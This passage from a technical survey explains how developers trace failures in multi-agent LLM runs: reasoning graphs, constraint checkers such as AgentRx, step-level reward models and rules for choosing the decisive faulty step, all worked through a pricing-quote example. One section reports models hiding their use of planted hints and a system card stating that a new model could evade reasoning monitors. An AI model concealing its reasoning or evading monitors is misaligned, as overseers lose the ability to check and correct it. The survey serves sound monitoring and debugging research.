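where $q_t$ is the current sub-query, $S_{t-1}$ the solutions so far and $C$ the document collection. The program itself passes these inputs along, so it knows what each step received. This suits questions that break down neatly in advance. Even then, the method works best when the model gets the retrieved passages, its notes and the Prolog answer together and reasons freely to a final answer, so the last step is ordinary text again.

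Another way is to let the model reason freely and have a person or another model annotate the text afterwards. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), GPT-4o labelled every sentence of a solution and listed the earlier sentences it depended on. Annotation works on any readable text and can't affect the reasoning, but the annotator can invent links or miss them. Annotating long texts also takes many model calls. Lee and colleagues ask the annotating model about one step at a time, while Banfi and colleagues ask about every pair of steps, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ questions for $n$ steps.

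Developers could instead train a dedicated model to build graphs. Lee and colleagues suggest using their annotated texts to train smaller and cheaper models for this, but they have not done so. Banfi and colleagues train a model, but only to predict from a finished graph whether the answer is right. To draw the links in the graph, they prompt an ordinary Llama model.

*DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of failed agent runs, combines a language model with an ordinary program. The model uses the message formats to derive rules for matching related messages, such as a tool request and its result. The program then applies those rules to the whole log. Links that depend on what a message means still require a language model.

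For now, annotation afterwards seems the most practical choice for free text, and most of the evidence concerns it.

### ReasoningFlow and the errors nobody used

Lee and colleagues first annotated 31 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions by hand, about 2,100 steps in all. Two of four annotators worked independently on each solution. Their agreement was very high, at 0.89 on the labels and 0.92 on the links (Krippendorff's alpha). However, the annotators were co-authors who knew the scheme well. They also all started from the same division into steps, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where a step begins.

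The researchers then had Gemini models annotate 1,260 texts containing about 247,700 steps. Five models wrote these texts to answer 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 24 debating questions. Three of the five were large reasoning models: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B. The annotation cost about $2,600.

The automatic links were much less reliable than the human ones. On the hand-annotated solutions, the best model's links agreed with the human annotators' at an alpha of 0.68 and had an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines the share of the model's links that are correct with the share of human links it found, and 1 is perfect.) When a person instead corrected the automatic annotations of 30 texts, the score was 0.87, but people tend to leave plausible links in place when editing. For 289 of the 1,260 texts, the researchers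 had to use a weaker model with a score of 0.58.

Mistakes like these compound along a path. If a model found each link independently with probability 0.65, it would find all three links from s2 to s8 about 27% of the time. This estimate is probably too low, because the score also counts a link with the wrong type as an error, but a single missing link can still remove the real cause from a slice.

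Better models may do somewhat better, but long texts remain difficult to turn into even simpler graphs. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups the steps into larger blocks, so that a reader sees the overall strategy first and can open a block for the details. On 130 texts, the best of five models scored 72 out of 100 for the similarity of its graphs to reference graphs drawn by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by people.

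The graphs in ReasoningFlow are sparse. On average, a step has between 1.3 and 2 incoming links, so a text of 456 steps has fewer than 1% of the links it could have. This is why slicing can remove so much. Lee and colleagues had another Gemini model mark the wrong steps in the mathematics and science texts, and then checked whether each one led to an answer:

| What happened to the wrong step (reasoning models only) | Share |
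|---|---|
| The answer never used it | 79.6% |
| The answer used it but was right anyway | 6.0% |
| It led to a wrong answer | 14.4% |

These are averages over six combinations of model and test. If each of the 8,134 wrong steps counts equally, the shares are 83%, 6% and 11%. Either way, a tool that flags every error in a long piece of reasoning mostly flags errors that did no harm.

The annotations behind these shares contain some mistakes. The researchers checked 153 of the steps marked as wrong and judged that about 20% were not errors. They also checked 30 of the unused errors. In three cases, the answer did use the step, but the annotation had missed the link. In most of the others, the model had switched to another approach or explicitly corrected itself. The main result therefore looks solid for these models.

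Investigators are looking for the errors that led to a wrong answer, but the share of these errors is far less certain because it depends heavily on which model draws the links. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics texts, the unused share barely changed (89.3% and 89.7%), but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

The result also doesn't hold for every kind of model. In solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, which has no special training in long reasoning, only 34% of errors in mathematics and 39% in science were unused. The model writes shorter solutions with less backtracking, so an error is more likely to matter.

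Two other findings can help an investigator decide where to look for errors. Reasoning models corrected themselves mid-reasoning about 19 times per text, and 84% of the corrected steps were right, compared with 64% of the originals. In the mathematics and science texts, steps that the model later approved of were right 78% of the time, compared with 46% for steps that it later rejected, so a rejection is not proof of an error.

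Lee and colleagues also mark whether an error starts in a step or is inherited from an earlier one. In the analyst's reasoning, step 5e introduces an error and step 5f inherits it. A checker needs the graph to tell the two kinds of error apart.

### CoT2Graph and the shape of failure

The method of Banfi and colleagues, CoT2Graph, asks how much the shape of a graph reveals without its text. Llama-3.1-8B reads each pair of steps and picks one of six relations:

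- *inference*: the later step follows directly from the earlier one
- *background*: the earlier step supplies knowledge or assumptions that the later one uses
- *observation*: the later step comments on the earlier one
- *meta-reflection*: the later step plans or checks the reasoning
- *repetition*: both steps say the same thing
- *none*: the steps have no meaningful relation

It also rates the strength of each link from 0 to 10. The method then merges repeated steps into one node, which can create loops. The slicing program can still handle loops because it never adds a node twice.

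A wrong *none* label leaves a link out of the graph. To check the labels, two people and a Claude model independently labelled 95 pairs from three texts. Llama's labels matched the majority label on 85% of the pairs (a kappa of 0.82). Llama had labelled 19 pairs *none*, and for three of those the majority label was a link. This is a tiny sample, but a text of 62 steps, the average length in the main test, has 1,891 pairs. If most of them are unrelated, an error rate of even 5% among the *none* labels would mean dozens of missing links.

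Banfi and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from the graph alone whether the final answer was right. They compared it with a method that uses only the length of the text and with an earlier method that represents reasoning as a tree. The table gives the accuracy on GPQA.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Length only | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
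| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph helps a little, and most of that help seems to come from the types of the links. Without the types, the first model's accuracy fell to 66.1%, about the same as with length alone. A simpler network that averaged the features of all nodes and links, without following links between steps, still reached 68.4%. The difference between 68.4% and 70.5% is within the variation between test splits. As with Zhao's rewired graphs of agent runs, a prediction can be fairly good without showing that any particular link is correct.

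When the network correctly predicted a right answer, it relied most on steps in the first 20–25% of the text, where the model planned its approach. For wrong answers, it relied most on steps nearer the middle, often ones that merged many lines of reasoning. An investigator might check these merging steps early. But the analysis only shows which steps the network relied on, and the paper notes that it doesn't establish what caused the errors.

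The shape of the graph gives almost no indication of which step is false, so someone still has to read the steps. A version of the network trained to classify single steps recognised 66.5% of redundant steps, but only 7.9% of steps with an error such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. That makes sense, because 5e would have the same links if the analyst had read the rule correctly.

### Whether the text shows what the model computed

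All these graphs describe what a model wrote. The main objection to using them is that the model may have reached its answer in some other way that the text doesn't show.

Lee and colleagues tested how well the written links match measured influence, using a method from *Thought Anchors*. It hides an earlier step $s_i$ from the model and measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for the words of a later step $s_j$:

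$$D(i,j) = \frac{1}{|s_j|} \sum_{t \in s_j} \log \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{-i}\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for word $t$ (strictly, a token, which can be part of a word) given the full context, and $p_t^{-i}$ is the distribution when $s_i$ is hidden. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. If the written links reflected this kind of influence, linked pairs should score high.

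For both models tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, using the scores to find the written links did not work significantly better than connecting each step to the few steps just before it. The researchers also checked 30 pairs with extremely high scores but no written link, and only 23% of these were annotation errors.

The experiment gives no support for reading a link in the graph as a cause. But it does not prove that the written reasoning is fiction, because the measure has weaknesses. Nearby text affects wording regardless of the logic, and hiding a result changes little if the model has repeated it elsewhere.

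Other experiments give more direct evidence of the same problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints to the answer in test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) separates steps that affect the answer from decorative ones. The 6% of errors in ReasoningFlow that fed into a right answer are also consistent with this, though some of those answers will be lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

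The problem may be getting worse. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, that models of this class could evade the programs that monitor their reasoning. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the model's reasoning. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

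The finding rests largely on tests in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. An agent that computes prices has no obvious reason to deceive a monitor. Still, an investigator can't assume that newer models' reasoning will be easier to trace.

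### What the log can settle

Much of the graph doesn't depend on the reasoning text, which is a good reply to the objection. The tool log shows that the retriever opened the old price list. The saved messages show that the calculator received a price of 40 and the claim that no discount applied. These facts hold even if every sentence of the analyst's reasoning was invented.

*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, takes most of its links from such records. A tool's response depends on the call that requested it, and an observation depends on the action before it. For written reasoning, the method uses the crude rule that each step depends on the previous reasoning step and on any observations it refers to.

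Records also help narrow down what could have influenced a step. A model call can use only its input and what the model learned in training, so a slice that keeps every saved input will not miss a document that mattered. It will also keep many that didn't matter, including the delivery table if that was in the analyst's prompt. A slice based on the written reasoning is smaller but might leave out the real cause. It seems sensible to start with the smaller slice and check the larger one before ruling anything out.

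The records still don't show why a single call gave its output. At s5, the written reasoning suggests a misreading at 5e, but the analyst may instead have copied an example in its instructions in which no order earned a discount, then written 5e to justify the result. A developer would fix the first problem by rewording the rule and the second by changing the example. To find out which problem occurred, the developer would have to rerun s5 without the example, ideally several times, and see whether the misreading disappears.

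### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Some providers withhold the reasoning text and return only the answer or a summary, which another model may have written. Lee and colleagues studied only models whose full reasoning anyone can read, and they warn that closed models might behave differently.

A summary can leave out the step an investigator needs. If a summary reduced the analyst's seven sentences to "I checked the discount rule and found that the order does not qualify", it would omit the threshold of 200. A graph of that sentence would still look sound, with one correct source and one conclusion. The log should therefore label summaries and, if possible, record what wrote them.

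Developers can recover some of the detail by requiring each agent to include its working in its answer, with a source for every claim. The analyst would then have to state the threshold it used, and the checker could compare that threshold with the rule. The method of Liu and colleagues needs only this kind of text, so it works on closed models. The written working may still differ from the hidden reasoning, but it is recorded in the output, so others can test its claims.

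Some reasoning may never be written as text. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. In general, a model that uses this technique passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more work without writing more. If that is how Astra works, even its complete reasoning text would omit some intermediate results. An investigator would have to treat a call to the model as a single step, with recorded inputs and an output.

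## Checking intermediate outputs against constraints

An investigator can check a step's output against constraints, the conditions it must meet, even when the reasoning behind it is hidden. Anyone with the discount rules can see that "no discount applies" is wrong for 120 units, however the analyst reached that conclusion. A verification agent is a model or program that checks other steps and does not do the task itself. The checker at s7 is one, although it did only part of its job.

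A verification agent can work during the run, when it can hold back a faulty output and have the step repeated, or after the run, when it can only diagnose. Checking during the run can be worthwhile because, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench*, an agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file the way a model can revise a wrong line of algebra. But a checker that works afterwards can read the whole record and usually knows that the run failed, and a false alarm wastes only some reading time. During the run, a false alarm makes an agent redo sound work, and the second attempt may be worse than the first.

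### How AgentRx works

AgentRx, developed mainly at Microsoft, is a system for diagnosis after the run. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AGENTRX*. It works in five stages:

1. **Common format.** An adapter converts the log into an ordered list of steps, each with its agent, tool and content. A new agent system needs only a new adapter.
2. **Global constraints.** A language model reads the tool schemas, which define the inputs and outputs of each tool, and the organisation's policy if there is one. From these it writes constraints that hold for every run.
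3. **Dynamic constraints.** The model writes further constraints that depend on the task and on what has happened in the run so far, such as the contents of an earlier tool result.
4. **Checking.** AgentRx applies the constraints to each step and logs every violation with its evidence.
5. **Judging.** A language model reads the run and the list of violations, then names the step at fault, which Barke and colleagues define as the first failure from which the run does not recover.

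Each constraint $C$ has two parts. The guard $G_C$ determines whether the constraint applies to step $k$, for example because the step calls a certain tool. The assertion is the condition itself. The result of a check is

$$\text{EVAL}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if } G_C(k) = 0, \\ (\text{satisfied or violated},\ e) & \text{if } G_C(k) = 1, \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the evidence. Without guards, a rule about refunds would produce a violation at every step that has nothing to do with refunds.

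Some assertions are short programs, which compare values exactly but can pick the wrong values to compare. In one run, a shop's agent told a customer how many T-shirt options were available. The generated program finds the latest product data, counts the options marked as available, and compares the result with the number in the agent's message. If the message has no number next to the word "available", the program uses the first number in the message, which could be a size or a price. It would then report a violation that never happened.

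Other assertions need a language model to check them. For example, one requires that before the agent changes a customer's order or address, it describes the change and the customer then agrees to it. The model judges each part as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear, and unclear parts don't count. If every part is unclear, the step passes. This rule reduces false alarms but misses some real violations, especially when the log has little detail.

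The judge's instructions include a warning that some violations may be false or irrelevant, and the judge can overrule them if evidence from the rest of the run supports a different conclusion.

### Three constraints for the pricing run

| Constraint | Guard: applies when a step | Assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list is current | takes a price from a list | the list is the one in force on the day of the quote | violated at s2 |
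| 10% discount from 100 units | decides on the discount | the discount is 10% if the quantity is at least 100, otherwise 0 | violated at s5 |
| Total is consistent | computes a total | total = quantity × price × (1 − discount), using the inputs the step received | satisfied at s6 |

The first and third are global, since they would hold for any quote. The second depends on the rule that the retriever fetched at s3, so AgentRx would have to write it as a dynamic constraint. The log of violations would then have two entries:

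```
s2   price list is current          opened version 6; version 7 is in force
s5   10% discount from 100 units    quantity 120; analyst reported 0%
```

The assertion holds at s6 because 120 × 40 × (1 − 0) = 4,800, even though the right total is 4,860. It should hold, because the calculator made no mistake. If the third constraint used the current price and the right discount instead, it would fail at s6, and a reader might start repairing the calculator. That stricter version makes sense as a last check before the quote goes out, when stopping a wrong number is more urgent than finding its origin.

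The log has no entry for s7 either, but only because none of the three constraints covers the checker's duty to look at sources. A step without violations has passed only the constraints that someone thought to write. The price constraint also can't be checked unless the log records the list's version number. Nian and colleagues showed that a similar rule was undecidable without the right field.

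### How much the constraints help

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs in which people had marked the step at fault. The runs came from four sources:

- τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers of an online shop
- Flash, a system that investigates faults in cloud services
- Magentic-One, the general-purpose team of agents that also appears in TraceElephant
- a mixture of runs from two earlier collections

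The important baseline is the same judge, GPT-5, given the run but no constraints. Step accuracy in the table is the mean of three repetitions. The "best setting" is whichever of several AgentRx versions was most accurate on each source. The "fixed setting" is a single version used throughout, which writes constraints step by step and gives the judge the violations and a checklist of questions about each type of failure.

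| Source | Failed runs | Judge alone | Best setting | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| Earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Even at its best, AgentRx found the right step in only about five more of the 39 τ-bench runs and fewer than two more of the 44 Magentic-One runs. The results for the best settings also look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose those settings on the same runs they report. On Flash, the 82.5% came from the checklist without violations. Violations alone reached 81.7%, a difference within the variation between repetitions. Flash runs have a median of only three steps, so the judge required little help.

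On Magentic-One, where the median run has 33 steps and the longest has 130, the fixed setting brought the judge closer to the right step even when it missed. The average distance fell from 22.5 steps to 12.4. That would save a developer some reading, but an average distance of 12 steps is still large.

The paper's headline figure is a 75% average improvement in finding the step, which is much larger than any gain in the table for two reasons. It is a relative gain, so a rise from 18.8% to 42.7% on τ-bench counts as 127%. It also compares AgentRx with an adapted version of the method from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which was less accurate than AgentRx's own judge was without constraints. That method scored 18.8% on τ-bench, 64.3% on Flash and 32.6% on the earlier collections, while the judge alone scored 29.9%, 80.2% and 51.9%. The best settings improve on the judge alone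 by about 19% on average in relative terms. The constraints and checklist account for that gain, and the rest of the 75% comes from starting with a better judge.

The gain also depends on the judge. With OpenAI's older o3 model, violations and the checklist together raised accuracy from 29.1% to 34.2% on τ-bench and from 61.9% to 69.8% on Flash. On the earlier collections the gain was about two points, and on Magentic-One accuracy fell from 34.1% to 33.3%. So constraints seem to help in shorter runs with clear rules, but the evidence that they help in long, open-ended ones is weak.

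### The cost, and violations that mislead

At the GPT-5 prices used in the paper, the judge alone cost USD 0.05 per run. AgentRx cost USD 0.18 per run, about 81% of which went to writing constraints. Both are cheaper than human annotation, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for all 170 runs.

However, the USD 0.18 is for a version that reads the whole run once and writes all the constraints together. Writing them step by step costs more. The results comparing the two are mixed, although Barke and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step version is consistently better. When the judge was given both the violations and the checklist, the cheaper version was slightly more accurate on τ-bench and Magentic-One. On the earlier collections it scored 50.4%, no better than the judge alone, while the step-by-step version reached 61.5%, so a team would have to try both on its own runs.

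The researchers also looked at cases where the violations made the diagnosis worse. In a Flash run, a database query failed because the agent could not reach the database. Most of the constraints, though, checked whether the agent had used a prescribed query and chosen the right group of servers. The resulting violations filled the log and pointed the judge towards a badly formed request instead of a broken connection. In an optional stage, a model removes constraints that look like false alarms before they reach the judge.

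In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, when it had not. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request, and the agent gave an unsupported answer. AgentRx identified the block as the critical error instead of the earlier mistake about the download. The same thing could happen in the pricing run if the only constraint were on the final total. That constraint would fail at s8, and a judge might blame the writer for repeating a number that was already wrong at s6.

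### Holding back an output until it passes

In *Meta-Agent*, Xu and Tai (2026) present a system that checks outputs during the run. It reads a task description, divides the task into parts and creates an agent for each. Every agent gets a contract specifying its inputs and required outputs, along with criteria for checking what it produces.

The system checks each agent once before the run starts. A program checks that the agent's code is well formed, and a model simulates the agent's behaviour on sample inputs. If the agent fails, the system returns to the stage that caused the problem, such as the search for background information, and rebuilds that part.

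During the run, a verifier tests whether each output $y_i$ meets the criteria $C_i$ before any other agent receives it. If not, the verifier classifies the error, and the class determines what happens next:

| Class | Meaning | Response | In the pricing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | the agent had correct inputs and made a mistake | repeat the step with the verifier's comments | the analyst reads the discount rule again |
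| Upstream | the mistake came from an earlier agent | repeat the earlier step, then this one | a wrong total at s6 sends the retriever back to the price list |
| Structural | the division of the task is at fault | plan that part again | no agent has the job of finding out which list is current |

One of the paper's examples is a function that must report whether any two numbers are closer together than a threshold. Suppose the finished code also accepts numbers exactly that far apart. The error is upstream if the agent that analysed the task never mentioned the strict limit, and local if it did but the programming agent ignored it. Classifying the error therefore requires knowing what each agent received, which is another reason to log complete inputs.

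With GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 on six tests of coding, mathematics and reading, against 80.3 for AFlow, an earlier system that designs agent workflows automatically. It scored lower than AFlow on one of them, HotpotQA. Xu and Tai report a single run of each test, so small differences mean little. On the reading test DROP, removing the check before the run lowered the score from 82.7 to 75.6, more than removing any other component did. This doesn't show how much the checks on intermediate outputs contribute. The main experiments measure only whether the final answers were right, and a system can recover by repeating steps even if it often picks the wrong class.

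Repairing only some errors can make the result worse. With a check on price lists but none on discounts, the pricing team would send the worse quote of 5,400. The log should keep every rejected attempt, or an auditor would not learn that the first price at s2 was wrong.

### Checks without an outside reference

All three pricing constraints compare a step with something outside it, such as a rule or an earlier output. Much written reasoning has nothing like this to check against. In stepwise confidence attribution, Liu and colleagues instead compare a solution with other attempts at the same question. They sampled 20 solutions to each question and kept those with the right final answer. Correct solutions tend to pass through the same intermediate results, so a step that matches nothing in the kept solutions is suspect.

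The simplest version scores step $t_{ij}$, the $j$-th step of solution $i$, by how well it matches the steps of each correct solution $S$, averaged over all of them:

$$c_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\max_{t' \in S} \text{sim}(t_{ij}, t')\Big].$$

Here sim is the similarity in meaning between two steps. A variant takes the mean match within each solution instead of the best match. A second version finds the parts that the solutions' graphs share and trains a small network to recognise steps that belong to them. The table gives this network's AUROC (also called ROC-AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one.

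| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| MoreHopQA (several linked facts) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The scores are useful for deciding which steps to read first, but not for blocking a step. On competition mathematics, the hardest of the three, the scores for two of the models are not far above guessing. On school mathematics, the simple version sometimes did as well or better. The scores can still help models correct their answers. When models retried MoreHopQA questions they had answered wrongly, showing them the suspect steps raised their success rate by up to 13.5% compared with only telling them that the answer was wrong.

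This approach could work well for the analyst's mistake. If 20 analysts read the discount rule and most of them apply the 10% discount, the claim at 5e about a threshold of 200 units would stand out. It would not reveal the problem with s2, because every attempt that used the old price list would take the same price from it.

### Step-level reward models

A process reward model scores each step instead of only the final answer. Developers use these scores to train models and to choose among several attempts at a task, but the scores can also point to likely errors. Training such a model usually requires a human label for every step, which is expensive.

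*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train a process reward model without these labels. ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. The trained model did better on all four parts than the same base model did when prompted to act as a judge. So the base model already has some ability to find errors, and training can bring out more of it than prompting does.

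Agents that use tools are harder to check, because whether a step is right depends on the state of a website or database and on the rules that apply. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests step-level reward models on such agents, using both single errors introduced into known correct runs and errors that occurred naturally in complete runs. Larger and generally stronger models were better at checking steps, and reinforcement learning looked promising for making them more robust.

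Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs of tool-using agents. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps (a kappa of 0.767). The researchers then tested 20 language models as checkers. The models tended to label steps as correct and had trouble distinguishing harmless exploration from real mistakes.

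Three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the annotators could see the models' suggestions while they worked. Newer models may well do better, but a checker that disagrees with people on more than a quarter of steps would be hard to trust to decide whether to stop a run.

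Their labels also follow a rule that matters for tracing. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong too, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The pricing run would probably get these labels:

| s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The calculator gets −1 even though its arithmetic is sound. That score is reasonable if the aim is to stop a run that has gone wrong or to choose a better one. To find where the error began, an investigator would have to follow the graph back from s6 to the first steps with −1, which are s2 and s5.

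### Logic-based verification

Some systems translate rules into formal logic, so that a program can check them without any judgment of its own. VeriPlan, a system from 2025 that Xu and Tai discuss, turns constraints on a plan into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and checks the plan against them. AgentRx's rule about customer consent could take this form:

$$\forall k: \ \text{change}(k) \Rightarrow \exists\, i < k: \ \text{consent}(i, k).$$

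Under this formula, every step $k$ that changes an order must come after a step $i$ in which the customer agreed to that change. If the record marks changes and consents, a program can apply the formula without error to a run of any length. It will also give the same result every time, which a language model may not.

Producing the marks is difficult because someone or something has to decide whether "fine, but only the blue one" counts as consent to the change the agent then made. A model can get that wrong, and it can also mistranslate the rule. If it read the discount rule as the analyst did, it would write a formula with a threshold of 200 units, and a valid proof would confirm that s5 was right. Logic-based checks therefore suit rules about numbers, permissions and the order of events better than rules about meaning.

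### False alarms add up over a run

A checker that seems accurate on single steps can still be unreliable over a whole run. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and an agent completes 60 steps without a mistake. The expected number of false flags is

$$60 \times 0.05 = 3,$$

and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

If the checker's errors were independent, nearly every sound run would get at least one false flag, and checking several constraints per step would make the problem worse. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A checker that misapplies a policy might raise ten false flags in one run and none in the next. The average would still be three per run, but more of the sound runs would have none.

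Most flags can be false even in a run that contains errors. If two of the 60 steps are wrong and the checker catches 80% of wrong steps, it will raise 1.6 correct flags and 2.9 false ones on average, so only about one flag in three will be correct.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, offer a way to limit false alarms over a whole run, whatever its length. Their method takes the scores $S_1, \dots, S_t$ that any checker has given so far and asks how much more likely they would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds:

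$$M_t = \frac{p(S_1, \dots, S_t \mid \text{failure})}{p(S_1, \dots, S_t \mid \text{success})}.$$

If $M_t$ is 20, these scores are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The method raises an alarm when $M_t$ passes a threshold. To set the threshold, it records the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each past successful run. If only 5% of those runs ever went above a certain value, an alarm at that value will rarely interrupt a good run. The threshold accounts for checking after every step because it is based on each run's highest value.

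The threshold comes from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. To keep false alarms to 5% of successful runs with 95% confidence, the method needs at least

$$\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so 59 successful runs. In practice Sadhuka and colleagues used a few hundred runs, because the method also has to learn the ratio $M_t$. Across six datasets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than simpler ways of using the same scores. On one dataset, stopping runs at the alarm preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the text it would otherwise have processed.

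The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the past ones, so a team would have to repeat the calibration after changing the agent or its tasks. It also does not cover how many failures go unnoticed. The main limit for tracing is that the alarm applies to the run as a whole. An alarm at step 30 means that the evidence of failure has become strong enough by then, but the mistake may be at step 12.

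### Errors shared by the checker and the model it checks

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the analyst misreads the discount rule in 10% of quotes, and a checker misses 10% of those misreadings. If their errors are independent, the mistake gets through in 1% of quotes. If the checker is the same model and misreads the same wording, the rate could be close to 10%, and the check would add work and unearned confidence.

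This risk applies to the systems described here. Meta-Agent's verifier apparently ran on the same model as its workers, which was GPT-4o-mini in the main comparison and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another. AgentRx's τ-bench runs came from GPT-4o, but the newer GPT-5 wrote the constraints and judged the runs, so that test doesn't measure how well a model checks its own work.

The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. In the tests above, their method used solutions known to be correct. Without that knowledge, it treated the most common answer to each question as correct. On MoreHopQA this made almost no difference for Phi-4-reasoning, whose AUROC stayed at 0.66. About 80% of the solutions that agreed with each other were also correct. For Llama 3.1 8B the overlap was only about 28%, and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. When a model usually makes the same mistake, comparing its answers with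 each other mostly counts that mistake as correct.

Using a different model as the checker should help, though models that learned from similar text may still misread the same sentence. What the checker sees probably matters more. A checker that sees only the analyst's summary of the discount rule can only confirm that the summary is consistent, so it should read the rule itself, preferably before it sees the analyst's conclusion. For important rules, a person can write the constraint once and test it on a few known cases, such as orders of 99, 100 and 120 units.

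Even a perfect reader would approve the price of 40 if it had only the old list. The price constraint fails at s2 because it compares the version the retriever opened with a separate record of which version is in force. If that record were also out of date, the quote would pass every check.

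## Deciding which faulty step caused the failure

The constraints on the pricing run flag s2 and s5, and a constraint covering the checker's full duty would also flag s7. Someone still has to decide which of these steps counts as the cause. Long runs often pose this problem. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in 44 failed Magentic-One runs and found 295, nearly seven per run. Researchers use several rules to pick one step, and these rules can select different steps even when everyone agrees on what happened.

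### Rules for choosing the decisive step

The most common definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs with a label for the responsible agent and step. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$. Replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps be correct too. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success, so that $Z$ falls from 1 to 0:

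$$Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1.$$

If several mistakes are decisive, the rule takes the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1\}.$$

In the pricing run, this step is s2. No earlier step contains a mistake, and if s2 used the current price and the steps after it were correct, the total would be 4,860.

However, the formula assumes that all steps after a correction are right, so read literally, it always names the first mistake as the decisive step, even if that mistake was harmless. Correcting the first mistake leaves no others in the run, so the run succeeds as long as the task is solvable. If the retriever had looked up a wrong delivery time before it looked up the price, the delivery-time lookup would be the decisive step, although the answer never used it.

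This can't be the intention, since the same paper says that not every mistake leads to failure. Another reading is that later steps adapt to the correction but unrelated mistakes stay in place. The pricing run then gives a different answer:

| Only correction | Reported total |
|---|---|
| s2: current price | 5,400 |
| s5: discount applied | 4,320 |
| s7: checker covers sources as well as arithmetic | 4,860 |

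Only s7 leads to success, because a checker that did its whole job would find both problems and send the work back.

The people who labelled Who&When followed a looser rule. Under their guidelines, if several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the agent with the most serious one. They judged seriousness by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. This rule would not decide between the two mistakes in the pricing run, because either one alone would put the total off by the same amount.

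To apply AgentRx's rule, annotators marked all the failures in a run and chose the earliest one in the causal chain that the agent never overcame. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, the Who&When label marks an early failure, but the coordinating agent recovered from it by switching from the web-browsing agent to one that reads files. AgentRx's rule instead selects a later failure, when an agent invented a file or path and the run was lost. In the pricing run, AgentRx's rule also selects s2, since nobody corrects the price.

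For TraceElephant, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses the point at which failure became inevitable. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ steps of a run and $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ all the ways in which the system could continue from there. The decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every continuation in } \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}) \text{ fails}\}.$$

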